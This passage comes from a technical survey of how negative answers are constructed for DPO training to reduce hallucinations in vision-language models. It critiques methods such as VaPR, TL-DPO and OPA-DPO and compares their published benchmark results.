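The full method modestly reduced the share of hallucinated sentences in descriptions, from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4, from 51.2% to 49.1% for InstructBLIP and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5. MiniGPT-4's POPE accuracy in the random setting rose from 51.1% to 86.1%, but the untrained model had answered "yes" to nearly 99% of the questions, so much of that gain came from correcting this bias. LLaVA-1.5, which had no such bias, gained about one point. Its score on the reasoning part of MME, a test of general ability, fell from 355.7 to 313.9.

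GPT-4 sometimes labels correct sentences as hallucinated. In a published example about skiers, it marks the trees and the blue sky as hallucinated because no annotation mentions them, although annotators may have left them out. It also marks a sentence saying that snow covers the slope, even though it had accepted "a snowy slope" three sentences earlier. Zhao and colleagues checked about 250 sentences and found that about one in nine of those GPT-4 had labeled hallucinated was correct. Extra facts written by people raised GPT-4's overall accuracy from 88% to 96%, but the pipeline for the training data does not include them.

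Rewriting also does not make the two answers equally long. For the same skiers, GPT-4's first version of the false description has 83 words, and that of the true one has 38. The true version lost the doubtful sentences and also the remarks about mood that pad the false one. Training on that pair favours brevity as well as accuracy.

The drawback of this fix is that DPO lowers the probability of sentences that the model was unlikely to write. GPT-4's version of the negative keeps the model's factual mistakes but changes its wording. For example, MiniGPT-4 had written that the mood was "one of excitement and adventure", and GPT-4 changed this to an atmosphere that "exudes enthusiasm and a sense of thrilling exploration".

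### VaPR: editing only the words that answer the question

VaPR (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) matches the two answers by changing as little as possible. GPT-4o edits a correct answer from LLaVA's training data, working from the text alone. This is a form of injection, but it controls what changes much more tightly than POVID or BPO did.

The program first drops examples that are poorly suited to editing, such as multiple-choice questions and questions about reading text in the image. It then sorts the rest by keyword into ten categories, including colour, size, counting, position and captioning. Each category has its own prompt, because general prompts led to irrelevant changes and extra words. The colour prompt, for instance, allows only colour changes and small grammar fixes, and requires colours that the object could really have.

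One chosen answer describes three bears, "an adult bear and two bear cubs". The negative describes seven, an adult and six cubs. The numbers still add up, so the sentence does not contradict itself, unlike BPO's example of a street without cars. In another pair, the chosen answer places a toilet outdoors in the middle of the woods, and the negative places it in the corner of a tiled bathroom. The false answer is more plausible than the true one, so a model that relies on word statistics would choose wrongly. However, the wording of this pair matches less closely, because most of the sentence changes.

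An editor that often picks the same replacement creates another shortcut. If most false colours were purple, a model could learn to avoid purple whatever the image shows. VaPR therefore forbids the colours and counts that GPT-4o has used most, and updates this list every ten examples. For captions, GPT-4o lists the details, then the program randomly selects between half and three quarters of them to falsify. Yes/no questions are split equally between the two answers, which counters LLaVA's bias towards "yes".

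The final dataset has 30,000 pairs. Annotators, including some of the paper's authors, checked 500 of them and judged that 97% of the negatives were actually wrong.

Wadhawan and colleagues compared VaPR with earlier data by counting the words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and by measuring the difference in length. The comparison includes HA-DPO and POVID, as well as RLAIF-V and CSR, which both build pairs from a model's own samples.

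| Dataset | Word edits between the two answers | Average length difference, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 |

Part of the spread comes from answer length, because longer texts have more words to change. CSR contains only long answers, and VaPR's edit count rises to 19 on long answers. The average length difference also doesn't show whether length reveals which answer was rejected. In HA-DPO the rejected answer is longer in 59% of pairs, so length alone predicts the label poorly. In POVID the rejected answer is longer in 76%, which makes length a better predictor.

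Text-only language models have the same problem. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies pairs whose two answers come from different text models, and describes length as a trivial shortcut in some of them. In a set of math answers that differed little in length, a simple classifier could still tell the two models' outputs apart by formatting such as bold type. The paper links these differences to unstable DPO training and worse results.

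VaPR's gains are broad but uneven. Averaged over ten benchmarks, scores improved by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for the stronger Qwen2.5-VL. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

| Training | Open-ended questions (LLaVA-in-the-wild) | Adversarial questions (NaturalBench) | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 12.7 | 85.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on VaPR's chosen answers | 64.0 | 12.2 | 83.1 |
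| DPO on VaPR | 76.2 | 14.5 | 85.4 |

Higher scores are better on all ten tests. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone made the model slightly worse, so the improvement came from contrasting them with the negatives. The score on POPE, the only object-hallucination test among the ten, did not improve. None of the ten measures how often the model hallucinates in long descriptions, so VaPR's results are better evidence about answering questions than about captions.

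Wadhawan and colleagues also compared training on 10,000 VaPR pairs with training on POVID's 17,000 injected pairs for the same number of steps. VaPR did better on open-ended questions (74.4 against 67.2) and slightly worse on POPE (85.2 against 85.9). The datasets differ in tasks and in the balance of yes and no answers as well as in style, so a cleaner test would be to pad or rephrase the negatives in VaPR's pairs and train again.

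### Negatives that are too easy or too close

How much a model learns from a pair depends on how hard the two answers are to tell apart. The model soon separates a crude negative from the chosen answer by a large margin, after which the pair contributes almost nothing to training. When the negative is nearly identical to the chosen answer, the small difference left after the shared terms cancel may have nothing to do with the image.

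Wadhawan and colleagues tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which training has favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. It quickly reached 100% with POVID's pairs, which they attribute to differences in length and style between the two answers. It rose more slowly with VaPR's pairs and stayed below 100%.

Wadhawan and colleagues compared these with SIMA, a method in which a model writes two answers to each prompt and judges them itself. About 20% of SIMA's pairs were exact duplicates, and reward accuracy stayed around 50%. They suggest that near-identical answers remove the reference model's stabilizing effect. That explanation is doubtful, because every pair starts with a margin of zero however similar its answers are. A simpler explanation is that duplicates produce no gradient, and the model's own judgments of the remaining pairs may be close to guesses. MIA-DPO filters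 out both pairs with very different lengths and pairs with almost the same text.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found a similar imbalance in BPO's data. They ranked held-out pairs by difficulty and followed the margins of four equal groups during training. The hardest group stayed behind the easiest throughout. Instead of making new negatives, they change how strongly each pair counts. A pair is easy if CLIP finds the chosen answer a much better match for the image, or if a vision-language model gives it a much higher probability. The two gaps combine into a factor $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 2, which is larger for easier pairs, and the loss becomes

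$$-\log\sigma(\hat\beta\,\Delta)$$

Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving easy pairs less weight, which is true only later in training. The weight of a pair is proportional to $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\Delta)$. At a margin of zero, it is 1.0 for the easiest pair and 0.5 for the hardest. The order reverses at a margin of about 0.9, and at a margin of 2 the weights are 0.04 for the easiest pair and 0.12 for the hardest. The model therefore learns easy pairs quickly, after which they get little weight. Qiu and colleagues report that the method improves on ordinary DPO in both hallucination and general tests.

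The most direct experiment on difficulty concerns computer code, not images. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) study models that fill a gap in a program and sometimes call functions or use variables that do not exist. Stronger models wrote plausible but wrong completions to serve as hard negatives, and three smaller models judged each one without being told it was wrong. The fool rate is the share of judges that accept a completion as correct.

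Early prompts produced obviously fake names beginning with "Fake" or "Bogus", so Erfanian and colleagues told the generators to keep new names plausible. They divided the examples into three groups by fool rate, trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 5,000 examples from each, and measured how often it reproduced the real code exactly. It did so 32.7% of the time after training on the easy group, 37.4% on the medium group and 37.7% on the hard group. With 16,589 examples per group, the difference shrank to less than one percentage point.

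These runs used supervised fine-tuning on the correct completions only, so the model never trained on the negatives. The fool rate was used to find gaps in the code where a mistake is easy to miss. The finding supports choosing difficult examples, but it is only indirect evidence for using difficult negatives in DPO.

When Erfanian and colleagues ran DPO on 100,000 of their pairs, exact matches fell from 42.9% to 24.2%, while supervised fine-tuning raised them to 61.7%. The DPO model tended to write past the end of the gap. ORPO, a preference method that also trains directly on the chosen answer, reached 62.4% with the same pairs. Plausible, closely matched negatives therefore don't guarantee that DPO will train stably, at least for short pieces of code.

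A high fool rate may also occur because some negatives are correct, since a completion that convinces every judge may be a valid alternative to the original code. Image negatives carry the same risk, which grows as they get closer to the truth. In HALVA's snowboarder example, the "false" caption was also true. VaPR reduces this risk by replacing a known value instead of adding a new object. For example, if a picture shows four planes, "six planes" is wrong regardless of what else the picture contains.

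### Limiting training to the erroneous words

When two answers share a prefix, as in SENTINEL's pairs, they are identical up to the error. Words after the error still count towards the loss, even when they are the same in both answers, such as "on the table" after "plate" in one and "fork" in the other.

One remedy is to leave those words out of the loss, as HALVA does with its phrase-level loss. Yoon, Song and Park (2025), in *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*, do the same while keeping DPO's reference model. In their method, TL-DPO, a vision-language model answers questions about Visual Genome images, and a ChatGPT model finds the wrong answers and corrects them. The program records which words changed and calls them the target. If the model says that a clock reads "approximately 11:20" and the correction is "approximately 15:26", only the two times are targets. Writing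 $y_w^t$ and $y_l^t$ for the target words in the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t)}\right)$$

A second loss term uses a rejected image, in which a mask covers the object that the model got wrong.

Yoon and colleagues justify the restriction by assuming that the whole difference in reward between the two answers lies in the target words. From this they prove that training on the targets alone is equivalent to training on the full answers. The proof mostly restates the assumption, and it undercuts the case for the method, because if the other words made no difference, ordinary DPO would work just as well.

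The assumption is easy to check on the running example. Suppose that, partway through training, the log-probabilities have moved from the reference model's by these invented amounts:

| Words | In the chosen answer | In the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| "plate" or "fork" | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| "on the table" | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Total | +1.1 | −2.1 |

The full margin is $3.2\beta$, and the target words account for $2.5\beta$ of it. The other $0.7\beta$ comes mostly from making "on the table" less likely after "fork", which does not correct any error. The assumption holds before training, when every change is zero, and it always holds for a shared prefix. The method can help only because the assumption generally fails after the error.

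The results are strong, though they do not isolate this effect. Yoon and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each loss term alone and with both:

| Training | CHAIR, sentence level (lower is better) | CHAIR, object level (lower is better) | POPE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 |
| Rejected images only | 32.4 | 8.6 | 84.40 |
| Target words only | 14.6 | 6.1 | 89.64 |
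| Both | 20.1 | 5.2 | 86.95 |

Used alone, the loss on target words did best on two of the three measures. The experiments do not include ordinary DPO on the same pairs, so the gain could come from the data rather than the loss. Sarkar and colleagues came closer to testing the loss itself. Their phrase-level loss did better than HA-DPO's training on the same injected pairs, but their method also uses a different term to keep the model stable. TL-DPO's benefit also varied by model. The sentence-level rate fell from 18.4% to 7.6% on InternVL-2.5 but rose from 5.5% to 7.1% on a model based on Llama 3.

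A restricted loss also needs a true phrase to compare with each false one. A wrong time or colour has an obvious counterpart, but if the model adds a whole sentence about a fork that isn't there, the correction is often to delete the sentence, which leaves no target words in the chosen answer to compare.

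## Whether the negative must be something the model would write

HA-DPO's rewriting step made the two answers in a pair match in style by replacing the model's wording with GPT-4's. Some researchers think the matching style isn't worth the change in wording, because they believe DPO learns well only from answers the model in training would plausibly write. They apply this to both chosen answers and negatives, though most of their arguments and experiments concern the chosen answer.

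### What counts as on-policy

Yang and colleagues build their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), on this idea. They call an answer $y$ on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a small probability $\epsilon$:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m) > \epsilon$$

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" usually describes data that the current model has sampled, and any other answer is off-policy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the term the same way in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*.

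The two meanings of "on-policy" can classify the same negative differently. If GPT-4V inserts "fork" into a correct answer where LLaVA would probably have written it too, the negative is on-policy under the threshold definition, although LLaVA did not write it. A model that calls a bear a "person" when the photograph is heavily noised did write that word, but it would almost never do so for the clear photograph. Zhang and colleagues adopt the threshold definition, then describe P2-DPO's pairs as on-policy by definition because the model generated them. That doesn't follow, since the model generated many of those answers from altered images.

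The threshold also works badly for long answers. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.8, the answer's probability is about 2 in 10 billion, even though the model might well have written it. No single $\epsilon$ separates likely from unlikely answers of different lengths. Yang and colleagues measure the average log-probability per token, which mostly avoids the problem.

### Can DPO learn an unlikely chosen answer?

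Yang and colleagues' main argument is that DPO cannot learn a chosen answer the reference model would never give. It runs as follows:

1. DPO has the same optimum as an objective that rewards preferred answers and charges the model for moving away from the reference model.
2. The charge is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another: $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$.
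3. If the trained model gives an answer some fixed probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, that answer's term in the sum grows without limit.
4. The best model under this objective therefore gives no probability to answers that the reference model gives none.
5. So DPO can never learn a chosen answer whose reference probability is close to zero.

The first four steps are sound, but the fifth treats a probability close to zero as zero. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the penalty is always finite. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of $10^{-20}$ and training raises it to 0.1. The answer's term in the sum is $0.1 \times \log(10^{19})$, or about 4.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yang and colleagues use, the penalty is about 0.44, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

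Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the optimum directly from the training data. Write $\pi_w(y)$ for how often an answer occurs among the chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l(y)$ for how often it occurs among the rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two sides independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

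With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an answer that occurs 100 times as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its reference probability multiplied by $10^{20}$ before rescaling. Only a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Yu and colleagues make the same argument as Yang and colleagues from a similar formula, and correctly add that the multiplying factor is bounded, though the bound can be very large.

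Whether training ever gets near this optimum is a separate question, and here the argument has more to it. Yang and colleagues point to the weight on each pair, which shrinks as the margin grows. An off-policy chosen answer can become many times more likely than it was, which makes the margin large and the weight small, while remaining too unlikely for the model ever to write it. (Zhang and colleagues simplify this by saying that the margin goes to infinity as the reference probability goes to zero. They leave out that the trained model starts from the same tiny probability, so the ratio starts at one.)

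This matters more when the two answers differ in more words. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight falls to about 0.05 once the log-probabilities of the two answers have moved apart by 30 in total. If the answers are each 100 tokens long and differ throughout, that takes a shift of only 0.15 per token, which makes each chosen token 16% more likely and each rejected token 14% less likely. A correct word that started with a probability of 0.01 would have reached only about 0.012 when the pair had almost stopped contributing. If the answers differ in a single word, the whole shift must come from that word, and training will have corrected it long before the weight fades. The concern therefore applies to long chosen answers in another writer's words, and hardly at all to pairs like "plate" and "fork" after a shared prefix.

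### OPA-DPO's remedy

OPA-DPO keeps an expert's corrections as chosen answers but first trains the model until those corrections are likely:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts from an existing dataset, with random sampling so that its typical mistakes appear.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, the model's answer and a reference answer. It scores each sentence and rewrites the false ones with as few changes as possible. In one example it replaces a potted plant with a vase of flowers.
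3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce both the reference answers and GPT-4V's corrected versions. The fine-tuned model becomes the new reference model.
4. DPO then prefers the reference answer and the corrected answer to the model's original answer.

The loss in the last step also uses rejected images with 30% of their pixels masked, and a term that keeps the chosen answers from becoming less likely. It weights sentences by GPT-4V's scores. The stated aim is to focus on errors, but the published weights are largest for sentences without errors. Removing the weights raised the AMBER hallucination rate by only one point.

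To check their account, Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily and measured how likely several versions of the model were to write the revisions. DPO alone hardly changed the probabilities, while the full method raised them considerably. On the same answers, the KL divergence per token between the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and the trained model was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.276 after supervised fine-tuning.

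They attribute this to the KL penalty holding DPO back, but the learning rates offer a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning started at a rate of 0.00002 and DPO at 0.000001, twenty times lower, so DPO would have moved the model less even without the penalty. When DPO followed the fine-tuning and the chosen answers were on-policy, it moved the model even less (0.025).

The ablation compares the full method with the same DPO training without step 3. Yang and colleagues' results also include a model that had only the fine-tuning:

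| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER Hal (lower is better) | AMBER Cover (higher is better) | Object HalBench, by response (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

Adding fine-tuning to DPO roughly halved the smaller model's AMBER hallucination rate, from 22.6% to 11.6%. But the rate started at 34.7%, and fine-tuning alone lowered it by 11.5 points and DPO alone by 12.1, so the combination would reach 11.1% if the two gains added up. On this measure, the smaller model's results show no sign that fine-tuning made DPO itself work better. By contrast, the 13-billion-parameter model's rate started at 31.8% and fell by 10.4 points with fine-tuning alone, by 4.3 with DPO alone and by 19.0 with both. That is more than the sum of the separate gains,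 which fits Yang and colleagues' account.

Every DPO run uses the same rejected answers, which come from the original model before any fine-tuning. After step 3, these answers are, if anything, slightly less typical of the new reference model than of the old one, yet the results still improved.

### The claim about injected errors

Yang and colleagues also claim that training on injected errors raises the probability of the correct answer but does not identify the model's own hallucinations or substantially lower their probability. They offer no derivation or experiment to support this.

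The claim that the negative must be something the model would write needs its own support, because the KL argument does not extend to negatives. The KL penalty becomes large when a model raises the probability of an answer that is very unlikely under the reference model, whereas DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer. The objection to injecting hallucinations also cannot rest on the chosen answers being off-policy. Yang and colleagues count a correct answer as on-policy if it was part of the model's earlier fine-tuning data, and POVID takes its chosen answers from that data.

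The claim is plausible, and a small calculation shows how far it holds. Suppose the model has written "There are a knife and a" and can continue with only three words, with invented probabilities of 0.60 for "fork", 0.30 for "plate" and 0.10 for "spoon". The picture shows a plate but no fork or spoon. The chosen answer continues with "plate". The negative continues with either "fork", the model's more likely mistake, or "spoon", which it would write much less often.

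A model computes a score, or logit, for each word and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding $s$ to a word's logit multiplies its share by $e^s$ before the shares are rescaled to sum to one. For a word $k$, the gradient of $\log p(a)$ with respect to its logit is $1 - p_k$ if $k$ is the word $a$ and $-p_k$ otherwise. DPO uses the difference between the gradients for the chosen and the rejected word, so the $p_k$ terms cancel:

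$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\big[\log p(\text{plate}) - \log p(\text{spoon})\big] = \begin{cases} +1 & k = \text{plate} \\ -1 & k = \text{spoon} \\ \;\;\,0 & k = \text{fork} \end{cases}$$

At a shared prefix, DPO raises the chosen word's logit and lowers the rejected word's by the same amount. If the chosen word is "plate" and the rejected word is "spoon", the logit of "fork" doesn't change. "Fork" becomes less likely only because "plate" takes up more of the probability.

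| Negative | Step | Fork | Plate | Spoon | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | fork |
| Spoon | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 | fork |
| Fork | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | plate |
| Spoon | 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 | plate |
| Fork | 1 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 | plate |

After a step of 0.5, a model that always picks its most likely word still hallucinates the fork if it trained against "spoon", but not if it trained against "fork". After a step of 1, it says "plate" in both cases. "Plate" becomes more likely than "fork" at a step of 0.35 when the negative is "fork", and at 0.69 with any other negative. Training against the model's own error is therefore more efficient, but training against a different error still works if it continues long enough. However, a model that samples its words would still mention the fork with probability 0.41 after a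 step of 1 if it had trained against "spoon", compared with 0.19 if it had trained against "fork".

Both runs would show the same DPO loss, because the margin is $2\beta s$ whichever word is the negative. One model would still give "fork" the higher probability.

The calculation treats the three logits as independent. In a real model they depend on shared weights, and an update against "spoon" may also lower the logit for "fork", since the words occur in similar contexts. This would make injected errors more useful than the table indicates. The update could also lower the logit for "plate", which would make injected errors less useful.

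### Negatives the model wrote but nobody checked

A negative can be on-policy without containing an error. Suppose training pairs the correct word "plate" with a word drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. The negative is "fork" 60% of the time and "spoon" 10% of the time. The other 30% of the time it is "plate" again, and the pair has no effect. On average, a step of size $s$ raises the logit of "plate" by $0.7s$ and lowers "fork" by $0.6s$ and "spoon" by $0.1s$. Supervised fine-tuning on "plate", which uses no negative, produces the same update.

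Pan and colleagues prove a version of this for whole answers. If the chosen answers are fixed and the current model keeps generating the rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a term that keeps the model near the reference. They confirmed this with an 8-billion-parameter text model. After training on one set of prompts, DPO scored 37.6 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. On a broad knowledge test, DPO scored 62.0 and supervised fine-tuning scored 61.6.

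Sampling negatives from the model is therefore not enough, because the benefit over supervised fine-tuning comes from selecting the samples that contain errors. For mined negatives, a detector or judge makes this selection. This may partly explain why unchecked answers generated from the clear image made poor negatives in BPO's comparison.

### A proof about the most likely hallucination

Yu and colleagues try to prove that off-policy training leaves a model's main hallucination in place. They define success in the same way as the table above, as the point at which a correct word becomes more likely than the hallucinated one. Let $h$ be the hallucinated word that the model currently ranks first, $z$ the word that training pushes up, and $c$ any other correct word. Write $d_t$ for the lead of $h$ over $c$ after $t$ training steps, which is the difference between their probabilities. According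 to their Remark 4.1, $d_{t+1} \ge d_t \ge 0$, so the hallucination stays ahead of $c$ and its lead never shrinks. The proof rests on several conditions:

- Training uses the ordinary supervised loss on one target word and has no rejected answer.
- Only the final layer, which turns the model's internal vector into logits, changes.
- The steps are small enough to approximate continuous change.
- The word $c$ is not the target word $z$.

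The last condition excludes the case that matters most, the word that training is trying to promote. In the table example that word is "plate", and the question is whether it overtakes "fork". The remark compares "fork" only with other words, yet Yu and colleagues conclude that the hallucinated word stays ahead of every correct word.

The inequality is also reversed. In the proof, the new lead equals the old lead minus a quantity later shown to be zero or positive, so the lead shrinks or stays the same. The three-word example illustrates this. "Spoon" can stand in for $c$ because the proof doesn't depend on whether $c$ is true of the picture. One supervised step of 0.5 towards "plate" changes the probabilities to 0.46 for "fork", 0.44 for "plate" and 0.10 for "spoon", so the lead of "fork" over "spoon" falls from 0.50 to 0.36. With small steps, "fork" still does not drop below "spoon".

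The proof also gives the same result whether an expert or the model itself wrote the target word "plate", so it cannot distinguish off-policy from on-policy training. If the proof had included a rejected answer, it would have shown the difference between "fork" and "spoon" as negatives, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than the remark suggests.

### Yu and colleagues' classifier and two rounds of training

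The method doesn't depend on the proof. Yu and colleagues train a classifier to detect whether an answer contains any hallucination, because a judge that only ranks answers can still rank a false one first.

To get training data, Yu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer prompts from POVID's dataset. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that takes no images, rated 8,400 of these answers from 0 to 6. Its only information about each image came from COCO's object labels and the reference answer. Answers rated 0 to 2 were labeled hallucinated. Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to predict this yes-or-no label from the image, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Qwen2-VL-7B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of held-out cases. This figure doesn't measure how often DeepSeek-V3 was right, and the COCO labels it relied on are incomplete.

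Training then has two rounds, over about 6,400 prompts:

| | Chosen answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, which they call off-policy | The dataset's reference answer | A hallucinated answer from the model |
| Round 2, which they call on-policy | The model's answer with the lowest hallucination probability, if below 0.5 | The model's answer with the highest, if 0.5 or above |

In round 2 the updated model writes five answers to each prompt, and the method drops the prompt if all five are hallucinated or all five are clean. The chosen answer in round 1 doesn't depend on the model getting anything right, so that round can include errors the model makes every time, which round 2 would discard. Yu and colleagues give a different reason for this design. They say that training on reference answers makes the model write longer answers.

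Round 1 lowered the sentence-level CHAIR rate on Object HalBench from 55.0% to 48.7%. Round 2 lowered it to 13.67% with the ordinary DPO loss, and to 12.33% with a version that gives more weight to pairs whose margin is close to zero. Keeping the prompts that the filter would have dropped nearly doubled the data but raised the rate to 19.0%. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without the filter hallucinated in 65% of its answers, more than the untrained model's 61%.

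To compare on-policy with off-policy data, Yu and colleagues repeated round 2 with the dataset's reference answers in place of the chosen answers and left the negatives unchanged. This raised the rate from 13.67% to 24.33%. Both runs used the same rejected sentences, all written by the model itself, so the difference is evidence about chosen answers, not negatives.

Even for chosen answers, low probability may not explain the poor result. Reference answers also differ from the model's answers in style and length, and this mismatch within each pair may be the cause. Yu and colleagues observed that a second round with reference answers made the model repeat itself, as MiniGPT-4 did when HA-DPO's pairs mixed two writing styles.

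### Experiments that come closer

Claims about negatives often rest on comparisons of whole families of methods. For example, *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) attributes the better results of methods that take both answers from the model solely to their on-policy pairs. But these methods also differ from injection in their chosen answers, judges and data.

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* has a more controlled test. Its method, ViPSy, first prepares a list of objects that are probably in the image. The model describes the image several times, an image generator makes a new image from each description, and a judge notes which objects recur across the generated images and the original. The model then writes eight answers with this list in its prompt, and the judge picks the most and least accurate as the training pair. DPO scores both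 answers without the list in the prompt.

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* varies who writes the eight answers and keeps the lists the same. The score is an average of five hallucination measures from AMBER and Object HalBench:

| Writer of both answers | Average hallucination score of LLaVA-1.5-7B after training (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| (no training) | 25.24 |
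| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.00 |

The outside models are much stronger than LLaVA, and one model writes both answers in each pair, so a clash of styles within the pair can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that DPO learns more from answers close to the model's own. But the chosen answer and the negative change together, so the chosen answer alone could account for the gap. Using the list also helped, even though it moves the answers further from what LLaVA would normally say. The score was 3.72 with the list and 7.14, which is worse, without it.

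*Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (2024) comes closest to testing the negative alone. In a baseline for its own method, a model rewrites LLaVA's answers to make the chosen responses. After training, 11.3% of Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucinated object when the negative was LLaVA's original answer, compared with 15.6% when the negative was also a rewritten answer. This favours the model's own text, but the gap is about 13 descriptions out of 300, and rewriting may have changed the number and severity of the errors as well as the wording.

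The paper's main method, TPR, gives a different result. It splits the model's answers into topics, such as the time on a clock, and asks the model about each topic several times. It puts the best replies into the chosen answer and the worst into the negative, and the model smooths the text. Training with these assembled negatives gave a rate of 5.9%, against 6.4% with the model's untouched answer as the negative, a difference of one or two descriptions. On AMBER's yes/no questions the assembled negatives were clearly better, with 82.1% accuracy against 76.8%. An assembled negative is probably less typical as a whole, because the model would be unlikely to make all of its worst mistakes in one answer, though it did make each of those mistakes.

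Experiments on text suggest a modest benefit from using negatives written by the model being trained. Pan and colleagues replaced some of the rejected answers in a dataset with the model's own, keeping the average quality of the chosen answers the same. Replacing 10% raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when the chosen answers were of lower quality. With the better chosen answers, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Pan and colleagues did not use images or select the negatives for hallucinations.

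Zhang and colleagues try to measure directly how far a dataset lies from the model. Human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V scored −58.5 on average, against 12.4 and 45.6 for P2-DPO's two kinds of pairs, and they take a strongly negative score as a sign that DPO will learn poorly. The measure appears to be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the reference model. If so, it gives lower scores to pairs whose rejected answer is a mistake the model is likely to make. In the three-word example, "plate" over "fork" scores $\log(0.30/0.60) = -0.7$ and "plate" over "spoon" scores $\log(0.30/0.10) = 1.1$, yet training on the fork pair corrects the model sooner.

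### What would test the claim

A direct test would keep everything about the pairs the same except how likely the model is to make the error. SENTINEL's pairs are a convenient starting point, because each already has a shared prefix and a sentence with a hallucinated object. The test needs several versions of each negative:

- the original sentence, with the object the model itself hallucinated
- the same sentence with that object replaced by another absent object that the model rarely mentions there
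- the same sentence with an absent object of middling probability

The image, prompt, chosen sentence, reference model and number of pairs would stay fixed. A person should check that every replacement is absent from the image, since a detector could miss an object, and that the sentence still reads naturally. Researchers could record the probability of each false word under the reference model and see whether the benefit rises with it. A further run with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen sentences alone would show how much any of the negatives contribute.

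Earlier results cover parts of this design. In SENTINEL's experiment, GPT-4 rephrased both sentences, which changed the wording but kept the errors, and hallucination barely rose. SANTA's experiment with video captions changed the errors, and the model's own errors worked better, but the experiment used a different loss, and the errors differed in more than their probability under the model.

The test must also vary the length of training. By the three-word calculation, a short run should show a clear advantage for the model's own errors, and a longer one should show a smaller advantage when the model always picks its most likely word, so testing only one length could support either side. Besides AMBER's hallucination rate and coverage, the test should count how often each model still mentions the particular objects it hallucinated before training, because Yang and colleagues say injected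 errors leave that frequency unchanged.

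## How the choice of negatives changes measured faithfulness

Without such a test, claims about which negatives work best rest mainly on tables comparing complete methods, usually applied to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. These methods differ in their chosen answers, losses, images and amounts of data as well as in their negatives.

### Two tables of the same methods

Yang et al. and Yu et al. each published a table comparing their own method with others. Both tables include HALVA, POVID, HA-DPO, and RLAIF-V, which uses a stronger vision-language model to compare answers written by the model in training.

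The figures below are hallucination rates in percent, so lower is better. The figure before each slash comes from Yang and colleagues, and the one after it comes from Yu and colleagues.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Training examples | AMBER Hal | Object HalBench, by response | MMHal-Bench rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.7 / 34.7 | 55.7 / 55.0 | 61 / 61 |
| HALVA | 21,500 | 32.2 / 32.2 | 41.4 / 41.4 | 54 / 54 |
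| HA-DPO | 6,000 | 35.6 / 35.6 | 54.0 / 53.3 | 65 / 65 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 34.3 / 28.6 | 50.7 / 36.7 | 60 / 56 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2 / 16.2 | 16.0 / 14.7 | 38 / 38 |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6 / 11.4 | 13.0 / 14.0 | 45 / 45 |
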